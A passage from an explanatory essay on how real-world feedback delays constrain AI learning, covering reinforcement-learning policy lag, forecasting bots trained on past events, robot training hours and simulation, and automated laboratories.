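Developers of language models overlap waits by pipelining, which means training on finished attempts while others are still running. Some of those attempts then come from an older version of the model, and the number of updates made since is called the policy lag. Taylor and Taylor report that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. If that held for a task with a 30-day wait, a developer could update the model about every four days. The 50 rounds that took four years in the earlier example would take seven months, and the 1,000 rounds that took 82 years would take ten. These figures are optimistic because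 they assume that lessons from an outdated model are as good as fresh ones. Pipelining also shortens the wait only by a limited factor, because when attempts last weeks, training has to stop and wait once the lag reaches its limit.

### One bit at the end of a long attempt

Long attempts also provide little information for the computation they use. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model that predicts text gets a correction at every token, while one that practises a task and receives only a pass or fail result gets at most one bit of information for the whole attempt. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

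| Type of training | Tokens for each result | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Long reasoning problems | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 bits |
| Tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | about 1 million | less than 0.000001 bits |

An attempt provides at most one bit of information on average, and it provides that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, the average falls to 0.47 bits, and at 1% to 0.08.

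Ord gives reasons not to take the ratio at face value. The figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information in a text. Graders can give partial credit. Much of the information in text is also worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and he expects it to add less breadth than training on text did. The gap between models' results on gradable tasks and on companies' real work fits that expectation, though it could have other causes.

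The estimate is of information per unit of computation, not per month. Ord quotes the technologist Steve Newman, who warned that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month. That is true of one copy, but ten thousand copies would yield up to 10,000 bits at the end of the month, at enormous expense, and the model could then make its first update.

### How long should a training run last?

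The economics of chips put a further limit on slow learning. Epoch AI's nine-month figure for the longest sensible training run follows from a short calculation. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and chips offer about 1.35 times as much performance for the money, so the same budget buys about four times as much effective training each year. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date, and each run has to keep the methods and chips it started with. A run of L years then achieves an amount of training proportional to:

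**L × 4.05^(−L)**

This is greatest when L is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months to allow for uncertainty in the growth rates.

Experience stays useful much longer than algorithms do. A record of what customers did in March is still useful for training a newer algorithm in December. A developer could therefore gather slow experience for years and train a new model on all of it every few months. The time limit applies to each training run, not to the whole period of learning. Longer tasks might also lengthen individual runs, although *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025) describes this as unlikely in the short term.

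### Why haven't longer tasks slowed progress?

By METR's measure, progress hasn't slowed as developers moved to longer tasks. The length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. Progress should have slowed, because each attempt at a longer task gives so little information. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for the best explanation of what this argument had missed.

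In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests several answers. Developers may be getting far more out of the same chips, partly by fixing mistakes. In one story about GPT-4, the training code added up many small numbers at too low a precision, which can ruin the result. Progress in intelligence may also have slowed without anyone noticing, since people find it hard to rank models that are about as clever as they are. Finally, long tasks need qualities besides intelligence, such as persistence. In a well-known test with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, models gave up on versions that required hundreds of moves, even though they could make any short stretch of those moves correctly.

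Persistence, like the lesson to keep going left, matters over thousands of steps but may take few examples to learn. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes a compatible argument about training. It says OpenAI trained its Deep Research product on browsing and tool-use tasks with the methods it had used for o1, its first reasoning model. Lambert infers that training makes models more reliable at the individual parts of a long job, and that their ability to keep working through the whole job comes from prompting them and letting them run, not from a reward at the end.

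Lambert's account is an inference from a product announcement, but it explains the most. If models learn to do long tasks by combining skills from short ones, training can avoid most of the long attempts in Ord's calculation. Models also take hours to do tasks that take people weeks, so the results still arrive within a day. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect models to learn as quickly where the outside world takes months to respond. Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training directly on tasks with feedback after hours or days, because reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at similar problems, and the hardest problems rarely allow them.

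### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting world events is a good test of these ideas. The outcome can take months and reasoning alone can't reveal it, but a computer can score the forecast once the outcome is known. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots has competed with a team of ten professional forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question, where zero means a tie with the professionals.

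| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still ranked ahead of every bot. In another contest that summer, the Metaculus Cup, two AI systems beat more than 600 human forecasters.

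Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes similar claims of parity on a different test, ForecastBench. The company, which sells human forecasts, asks whether the top systems are forecasting at all or just aggregating market prices. The Metaculus organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which stopped the bots from copying those forecasts but not from copying public markets.

The bots improved mostly without practice at forecasting. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic explains that the best approach had been to give an ordinary language model well-researched background on each question. Mantic's system beat most of the professionals in the Metaculus Cup of autumn 2025 without any special training. General models had learned from text and from tasks with quick feedback, without waiting to see how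 thousands of their own forecasts turned out, and the skill carried over to forecasting, as Cotra thought it might.

Developers have since trained models specifically to forecast, using past events to avoid the wait. A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and *OpenForecaster* notes that anything after that date is already "in the future" for the model, whereas waiting for events to happen would take at least weeks. The developers know what happened, so they can grade each forecast immediately.

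The method works even for fairly small models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions until it matched or beat the accuracy of leading models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The trained model also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Mantic used about 10,000 questions on events from August 2024 to December 2025 to raise an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the best general models.

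Replay takes a lot of preparation. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a later model that does its own research. Prediction sites had settled about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026, but only 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates and off-topic or low-quality questions. Mantic therefore had language models write 45,000 more from the news. The agent's search tools also had to hide everything published after the date of the question. The training run would have taken about nine years under the usage limits of outside data services, so Mantic stored the data itself, including every past version of Wikipedia's pages. The finished agent was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, for a fifteenth of the cost.

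Real outcomes are also a noisy training signal. In a simulation of 250 possible worlds, Mantic found that an overconfident forecast scored better than a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, although it did much worse on average. To make training more stable, Mantic combined the score from the real outcome with the expected score if a reference forecast by several leading models were right. The reference forecast serves as a surrogate, and the real outcome limits the damage when the reference is wrong.

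Replay can't test forecasts that reach further ahead than the time since the model's cutoff. Mantic tested its agent on questions from after 15 September 2026 and published the results on 24 November, so no forecast could reach more than ten weeks ahead. To practise ten-year forecasts this way, a developer would need a model that had learned nothing about the past decade. The alternative is to wait for the real outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live system that stores each forecast, adds the reward when the event is settled, and then trains on the completed record. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds, but each round took as long as its questions took to settle.

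Replay also works best when the learner's choices don't affect the outcome. Taylor and Taylor had leading models manage a £100,000 betting fund through a past season of English football. The simulation could use the real results because the teams would have played the same way whatever the models bet. Every model lost money on average, so being able to replay a year doesn't mean models already handle a year of decisions well.

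A company's records are less helpful to an AI learning management. They show what happened after the reorganisation the managers chose, but not what would have happened under the ones they rejected. An AI can try to predict those outcomes, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the open problems. Nobody yet knows how far the forecasting bots' success extends to questions about what would follow if something else happened first.

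## How much real-world practice do robots need?

A robot usually gets feedback quickly. A camera can show within seconds whether the robot has dropped a plate, so robots seldom face the months of waiting that make management hard to learn. But the practice itself takes real time. In the formula for wall-clock time, a physical robot's speed-up stays at about one, because plates fall at the same rate however fast the computer is. Engineers can make the motors turn faster, but that changes the task. *GEN-1*, a 2026 post from the robotics company Generalist, explains that at higher speeds friction behaves differently and camera images blur.

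Part of every hour also goes to tasks other than practice. Somebody has to put the objects back after an attempt, which engineers call a reset. Grippers wear down, joints need repair, and a person often has to keep watch in case the robot breaks something. A program can instantly restore a simulated bank account, but not a smashed plate. Developers can therefore either add robots or get more out of each hour.

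### How many hours a fleet collects

The lifetime anchor's billion seconds come to 278,000 hours. A person who sleeps eight hours a day is awake for about 185,000 of them. Suppose a robot runs for 16 hours a day on 300 days a year and loses a quarter of that time to resets and repairs:

**16 hours × 300 days × 0.75 = 3,600 useful hours a year**

| Robots | Useful hours a year | Time to collect 185,000 hours |
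|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 51 years |
| 10 | 36,000 | 5 years |
| 100 | 360,000 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 3.6 million | 19 days |
| 10,000 | 36 million | 2 days |

One robot on this schedule takes longer than a person, while a thousand robots take less than three weeks. But each of the thousand practises for only 185 hours, or about 12 of a person's waking days. If none of them can hold a cup yet, they will learn little about washing up. Extra robots also cost far more than extra copies of a program, because somebody has to build, house and maintain each one.

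### Google's grasping robots

Early fleets were small, and some spent most of their time idle. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between six and 14 robot arms at Google made about 800,000 attempts over two months to pick household objects out of bins. A neural network learned to predict from camera images whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. The arms checked their own results by dropping whatever they held and comparing pictures of the bin, so people only had to change the objects and switch the system on.

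This took very few serial rounds of practice and retraining. The arms chose about half of their grasps at random, and the researchers updated the network that chose the rest only four times. More data helped. When emptying a bin, the network failed on 48% of its grasps after training on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, and on 17.5% after training on all of them.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) then applied reinforcement learning to seven arms. Their 580,000 attempts took about 800 robot-hours over four months. Seven arms working around the clock would have logged about 20,000 hours in that time, so these arms were collecting data for roughly 4% of it. The attempts came from several separate experiments, and staff swapped the objects every four hours, but only during business hours. At about 800 robot-hours every four months, the seven arms would need 77 years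 to collect a person's waking hours.

The researchers' algorithm could learn from attempts by earlier versions of the network, so they could test new designs on old recordings without moving an arm. A network that learned only from the recordings picked up 87% of unfamiliar objects. After another 28,000 attempts, made as the network learned, its success rate rose to 96%. The extra 5% of data removed more than two thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that practice exposes the network's overestimates. If the network overestimates a grasp's chance of success, it tries that grasp and the result corrects the estimate, whereas old recordings may not include that mistake.

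### Learning to walk in 20 minutes

A physics simulator avoids most of these delays. It stores the position and speed of every part of a robot, calculates the forces from its motors, gravity and contact with other objects, advances the simulation by a few thousandths of a second, and repeats.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 4,096 four-legged robots on a single graphics chip. In about 20 minutes, the network that controlled them learned to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground. It then walked a real robot up and down stairs. Earlier projects had needed between 12 and 120 hours of training for comparable skills. Each simulated robot took 24 steps between updates, at 50 steps per second, and there were 1,500 updates:

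**4,096 robots × 24 steps × 1,500 updates ÷ 50 steps per second ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 819 hours**

Google's robot arms had taken four months to collect about the same number of hours. Each simulated robot practised for only 12 minutes in a run of about 20, so the simulation was no faster than real life. All the time saved came from having thousands of robots that cost almost nothing and could return to their feet instantly after a fall.

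A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the expected distance went back to an easier one. The stairs' steps grew from 5 cm to 20 cm high as the robots advanced. Learning in stages took little time because each of the 1,500 rounds lasted less than a second.

Adding robots helped only up to a point. Each update used a fixed amount of experience, so having more robots meant a shorter stretch of walking from each. Learning suffered when that stretch fell below about half a second, which is too short to show what happens after a stumble. Rudin and colleagues got the best compromise between speed and quality with 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

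### The simulation gap

A simulator never matches the real world exactly. The simulation gap is the loss of performance when something learned in a simulator is used in the real world. For example, Rudin and colleagues' real robot mapped the ground with a laser scanner, and errors in the map made it less steady than the simulated one, so they had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's settings during training. Rudin and colleagues varied the ground friction from robot to robot, added errors to the sensor readings, and shoved each robot every ten seconds. Other projects vary the robot's mass, the strength of its motors or the delay before a command takes effect. A network that works in thousands of slightly different simulations has a good chance of working in the real world, even if none of the simulations is quite accurate.

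But more variation isn't always better. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of randomisation across 18 tasks. The effect depended on the task, the learning method and how far the new conditions differed from those in training. The study moved networks only between simulated worlds, so its results may understate the difficulty of moving them onto real robots.

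Hamed and colleagues also found that the method that needs the least practice is often not the fastest. PPO, a standard method that discards its experience after each update, needed more practice than two other methods but often produced a usable result sooner. Extra practice adds little time in simulation, but it would add a lot on a real robot, which has to practice in real time.

Even in simulation, reusing experience can speed up training for robots with more complicated bodies. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that stores simulated experience and trains on it repeatedly. A humanoid with 29 powered joints learned to walk without real-world walking practice, after about 20 minutes of simulated training, compared with three hours using PPO. Learning to climb real stairs took four hours of training, versus nearly 20 with PPO.

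### Why walking is easier to simulate than folding

Walking is well suited to simulation. A robot's manufacturer knows the size and weight of every part, and the feet touch the ground at only a few points. If the simulator gets a step slightly wrong, the robot can correct its balance with the next one. Rudin and colleagues could also speed up their simulator by checking for collisions only at the feet, lower legs, knees and body.

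Most of these advantages disappear when a robot folds a shirt. Cloth has no fixed shape, and it touches the fingers, the table and itself in many places. The robot's manufacturer knows nothing about the particular shirt. Small errors matter more too, because a little extra friction can stop a sheet of paper from sliding. Kim and colleagues note that complicated contact also takes more computation to simulate, so developers get less practice from the same chips.

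The difficulty comes more from contact than from using hands. Kim and colleagues list both four-legged walking and picking up objects with a simple gripper as successes of simulated training. Hands with many joints are much harder to train. According to Rudin and colleagues, OpenAI took several months to train a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube.

### Learned world models

Engineers can also have a neural network learn the physics from recordings. This network, called a learned world model, takes a camera image and a proposed action and predicts what will happen next. A robot's controller can use these predictions to test actions before moving an arm. If the recordings include enough examples of cloth, engineers don't have to write equations for how it moves.

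But a world model may predict badly when the robot does something that isn't in the recordings, and errors build up when each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. A controller trained inside the model may also learn tricks that work only because the model is wrong, much as a learner can exploit a faulty surrogate outcome. The remedy is to test the controller on a real robot and add the results to the recordings, which again takes real time.

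*RoboJEPA* (2026) studied world models trained on demonstrations by many kinds of real robots. Prediction error fell in a regular way as the models and the data grew, and the improvement carried over to planning. The study also mentions Dyna-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of human and robot video and tested by its makers on how well it predicts actions.

Better predictions don't guarantee that a robot will perform tasks better. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, compares several robot models in simulated kitchens. Cosmos Policy, which predicts future scenes as well as actions, succeeded in 67.1% of attempts. Xiaomi's own model, which maps images and instructions directly to movements, succeeded in 74.5%. World models also use computing time, and the one among the data-efficient methods that Hamed and colleagues tested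 often took more real time than PPO. For now, there is much less evidence that imagined practice can replace real practice for handling objects than there is that physics simulators can replace it for walking.

### Learning from human hands

Robots' largest recent gains in handling objects came from recordings of people. Traditionally, people collect examples by teleoperation, which means steering a robot by remote control. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes this as slow and expensive, and each operator ties up a robot. Xiaomi instead gave people handheld grippers with cameras, and they recorded more than 100,000 hours of work in homes, offices, shops and factories. Recording an hour of work still takes an hour, but grippers are much easier to hand out than robots.

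Generalist went further and collected data from wearable devices on people. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, and by April 2026 the company had more than 500,000. Other developers have used robots or combined several sources. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of robot. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) assembled 38,100 hours from public robot data and first-person videos. Its results suggest that developers may need less private data than many had assumed.

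| Collection | Hours | Main source | Waking lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 800 | Seven robot arms | 0.004 |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 20,000 | Nine kinds of robot | 0.1 |
| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | 38,100 | Public robot data and human video | 0.2 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 100,000 | People with handheld grippers | 0.5 |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | 270,000 | People with wearable devices | 1.5 |
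| Generalist, GEN-1 | 500,000 | People with wearable devices | 2.7 |
| Dyna-2, cited in *RoboJEPA* | 1 million | Human and robot video | 5.4 |

The largest collections now exceed a human lifetime of waking experience. Gathering the data takes much longer than training on it. Generalist's computers could process 6.85 years of experience per day, enough to go through all 270,000 hours of the company's data in under five days. Recording that much data would take 27 weeks at the rate the company was collecting it, about 10,000 new hours a week.

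To test how much this kind of data helps, Xiaomi trained models on different amounts of it, gave each the same further training on robot data, and then had them do chores such as tidying a sofa in rooms they had never seen. With no recordings from the grippers, the robots succeeded 26% of the time. With 2,500 hours of recordings they succeeded 53% of the time, with 10,000 hours 69%, and with 20,000 hours 75%. Each doubling brought a smaller gain, but success was still rising at 20,000 hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* also found that success kept rising between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of robot data.

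Generalist describes the trend with a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance improves with more data:

**prediction error = (constant ÷ amount of data)^α**

The exponent α determines how much data an improvement takes. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5, and about a thousand times as much if it were 0.1. The law predicts errors in a robot's next movement, not how often the robot finishes the job. A small error may do no harm when a robot puts away a towel but ruin the job when it threads a needle.

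More hours of the same kind may not fix this. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth and precision as largely separate, so a robot can adapt to new rooms and still be clumsy if it has too little practice at precise movements. Replaying old recordings also has limits. *Mind to Hand* (2025) borrows a rule from language models in which a robot learns a fixed percentage less from each repetition than from the one before. If the loss were 10% each time, the robot would learn only as much from endless replay as from ten times the original amount of fresh data. The study also found that robots trained with too little variety did badly when the lighting or camera angle changed.

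### The last few hours on a real robot

After learning from human hands, a robot still has to learn to use its own body. Generalist reports that GEN-1 needs only about an hour of robot data for each new task. The company compared three versions of its system on three jobs:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
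| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Half a million hours of recorded human work appears to have replaced most of the practice a robot would otherwise need. But Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on everything it has tried. Xiaomi's results on new tasks were more modest. With an average of nine hours of data per task, its robots succeeded 75% of the time at loading laundry, refilling a printer and two packing jobs. An older model, π0.5, succeeded 40% of the time. Each figure comes from only 40 attempts, so it could easily be off by ten points.

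Some robots also improve by practicing. Generalist's GEN-1 was trained partly with reinforcement learning, which helped it work faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist hasn't published how many hours of practice this took or how much of the improvement came from that practice.

The robotics company Sunday repeatedly trains its model, ACT-2, on difficult cases and failures that its own robots encounter. Clark reports that the robots then folded clothes successfully 99.1% of the time, with 778 successful folds across nine types of garment. Sunday also found that improvements from practice on its own premises carried over to unfamiliar homes, provided the model had enough general training beforehand. If that holds widely, a company's own robots can do the practice that its customers' robots would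 otherwise need.

Even a 99% success rate may be too low for many jobs. At 12 seconds per box, such a robot fails on about three boxes an hour. Testing for rare failures also takes real time. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. That takes an hour for boxes, but 50 hours for a ten-minute job such as packing a suitcase. Showing that the robot fails at packing suitcases less than once in a thousand attempts would take 500 hours. A hundred robots could finish the test in five hours, but a major change to the model may mean starting again.

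### A language model and a robot dog

General-purpose language models can take over some of the work without any practice on robots. In August 2025, Anthropic asked eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use the company's model Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) later gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands.

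| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five timed tasks | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The timed tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and laser scanner and writing a program to detect the ball. Opus 4.7 did these well, even though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. It failed the final task, which was to bring the ball back autonomously. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough. The human teams hadn't managed to program this either, though people could do it with a handheld controller after some practice.

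The experiment is strong evidence that a general model can quickly learn to operate an unfamiliar machine through software, but weak evidence about how much practice robots need. The robot could already walk, and none of the tasks required the model to develop low-level control of its movements. Opus 4.7 struggled with the ball task, which came closest to physical skill because it required constant small corrections.

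### Would an AI need years in a body?

Byrnes considered an objection to his estimate that a brain-like AI might train in 140 days. Suppose an AI could reach general intelligence only by spending tens of thousands of hours in a robot body, handling objects and talking to people, and copies couldn't share the work. Even infinitely fast computers wouldn't shorten that time, and thirty thousand hours would take almost three and a half years without a break.

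Byrnes thought this highly unlikely. He expected developers to train an AI mostly on videos, books and virtual worlds, with comparatively little real-world practice at the very end. As support, he pointed out that people who have spent their whole lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those people are moving from a rich world to a simpler one, and an AI would have to go the other way. Robots have since provided better evidence. Simulated practice was enough to get real robots walking. For handling objects, GEN-1 combined the experience of many people who worked at the same time, then needed about an hour on a robot for each task. Its training data did come from the real world at human speed, so Byrnes may have been too optimistic about videos and virtual worlds. But the objection depends on experience having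 to come in one long sequence, and this data didn't have to be recorded that way.

Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, not of hardware or data. With very little training, people can do useful work by controlling today's robots remotely. An AI that learned as well as a person could presumably do the same, and developers wouldn't need to visit a thousand homes to teach it to pick up dishes.

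The argument shows that current hardware is good enough for a lot of work, but not that it is as good as a human hand. Generalist notes that remote operators move more slowly and less fluidly, partly because they can't feel what the robot is touching. The argument also leaves out how much experience the operators bring. A 32-year-old operator has had 185,000 waking hours in a body, plus whatever evolution built in. GEN-1 likewise needs little robot data because so much training came before it.

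But GEN-1 has now learned from more than twice as many hours as that operator has been awake, and it still can't match an ordinary adult's range of physical skills. This supports Patel, because a lack of hours alone can't explain the difference. However, the hours aren't equivalent. A child chooses what to touch, feels the result and tries again, while GEN-1 learned mostly from recordings of what other people did. Kalashnikov and colleagues' robots improved sharply after a small amount of their own practice, so today's robots may be limited partly by the kind of experience they get.

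## Can laboratory and clinical experiments be hurried?

Robots usually get feedback within seconds. A biologist who changes a gene may wait a week for enough cells to grow, and a doctor who tests a drug may wait years to learn whether patients live longer. An AI that learned either profession by experiment would face the same waits unless it could shorten the experiments or learn from fewer of them.

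Most experiments have four steps: choosing what to test, preparing the materials, letting the process run and analysing the result. AI can speed up the choice and much of the analysis. Robots can prepare materials faster and work through the night. The process itself, such as cells dividing, a battery ageing or patients recovering, usually takes as long as it did before.

### How much faster thinking helps

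Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the total saving when only one part of a job gets faster:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)**

Here f is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time and becomes 20 times faster. The whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster, and could never become more than 1.25 times faster even if that stage took no time.

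Suppose a cell experiment takes 20 days: five to choose and plan it, three to prepare it, ten for the cells to grow and two to analyse the results.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 1 |
| Planning and analysis 20 times faster | 13.4 days | 1.5 |
| Preparation also five times faster | 11 days | 1.8 |
| Everything except growth instant | 10 days | 2 |

The law assumes that the parts happen one after another. In a real laboratory they overlap, which can make faster thinking more or less useful than the table indicates. A scientist can plan the next experiment while the cells grow, so the planning already adds no time. If the incubator is booked until Thursday, finishing the plan on Monday instead of Wednesday saves no time.

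Drug development is slower, and AI most speeds up the work before human trials, which takes less time than the trials themselves. OpenAI puts the median time for testing an innovative drug in people at 8.3 years, out of 12 to 15 years from research to approval. Even if everything before the human trials took no time, the whole process would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times faster.

That calculation covers a single successful drug, but most drugs fail. According to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), sceptics think the failure rate could stay at around 90%. At that rate, a company that tested one drug after another would need ten attempts on average to find one that works. If choosing better drugs to test raised the success rate to 50%, it would need two, and would reach a working drug about five times as fast even though each trial took just as long. Companies test many drugs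 at once, so much of the benefit would be lower costs. The time saving is greatest when researchers must learn from one failure before developing the next drug.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

Several laboratories now let software choose the experiments and robots carry them out. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory at the University of Illinois improved two enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. One was a phytase, which helps farm animals digest the phosphate in their feed but works poorly when conditions aren't acidic. A language model trained on protein sequences and a second statistical model proposed 180 variants of each enzyme, which robots built and tested. The laboratory used the results to train another model, which proposed about 90 new variants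 for the next round, each with one more mutation.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a much larger effort by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The companies wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures to test in plates with 384 tiny wells, Ginkgo's robots filled and incubated the plates, and a scanner measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture had made. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next round.

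| Project | Experiments | Rounds | Time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, methyltransferase | 446 variants | 4 | 4 weeks | 16 times the activity |
| Singh and colleagues, phytase | 448 variants | 4 | 4 weeks | 26 times the activity |
| Smith and colleagues | 29,527 mixtures | 6 | 6 months | 40% lower cost per gram |

Biology accounted for little of the six months. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation if each round's plates had run together. The rest of the time went on work such as filling 480 plates, ordering ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for and correcting solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. The work was already getting faster, as the first three rounds took four months and the last three took two. Laboratories like this one can still save a lot of time before the biology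 limits their speed.

GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the lower cost. Before the fourth round, it gained access to the internet, data analysis software and a new paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to oversee protocol improvements and handle the ingredients. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test.

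People were also essential to a materials project at MIT. MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* reports that the CRESt system explored more than 900 chemical recipes and ran 3,500 tests in three months. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Early results were hard to reproduce because small differences in mixing and processing changed the material. Cameras and AI models helped identify some of the causes, but people did most of the debugging.

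Automated laboratories can also produce results faster than anyone can interpret them reliably, and a material made quickly is of limited use until someone has identified it. A paper in *Nature* reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The journal later corrected the paper, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the work should no longer count as a settled discovery of new materials.

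### More experiments per round, or fewer rounds?

Robots mostly increase the number of experiments in each round. Smith and colleagues tested about 5,000 mixtures per round, far more than a person could prepare by hand. But as with the 100-digit lock, it takes a huge number of extra experiments to replace extra rounds. The best enzymes in Singh and colleagues' study had four mutations each, and there are up to 42 million ways to choose four from the 180 candidates. Testing every combination at once would have saved three weeks but taken about 95,000 times as many experiments.

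Better choices can reduce the number of rounds. One common way to choose is to give every possible experiment a score, which *The Calibration Turn* sets out roughly as follows:

**score = expected benefit + value of the information − cost − risk**

The second term rewards experiments whose results would change the scientist's mind, even if those experiments are unlikely to produce a good material. To save time, a planner could also penalize waiting, and would then choose a two-day test over a slightly more informative one that takes a month.

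Singh and colleagues' third round shows how much the choice of variants can matter. The researchers tested 36 variants made by the obvious next step, adding a third mutation to the best pair from the second round. Only 11% were significantly better than the best single mutation, and the model had ranked none of the 36 in its top 100. Of the 90 variants it ranked higher, 82% were significantly better than that mutation. A team that had followed the obvious strategy could have lost most of a week's round.

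General knowledge can also reduce the number of experimental rounds needed. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes one mixture at a time to match a target colour. A language model needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method that balances promising options against uncertain ones. Mixing dyes is an easy task, and each attempt took only about five minutes. The same reduction would save far more time if each attempt took a month, though good guesses may be harder to make on harder problems.

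At a week per round, the learner in the earlier example would finish its 50 rounds in just under a year. An AI could therefore learn much of laboratory biology in less time than a doctorate takes, if robots can do the work and a few dozen rounds are enough.

### Waiting for cancers to appear

For some outcomes, experiments can be shortened much less. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each image for risk. Two radiologists read the images with the highest score, and one read the rest.

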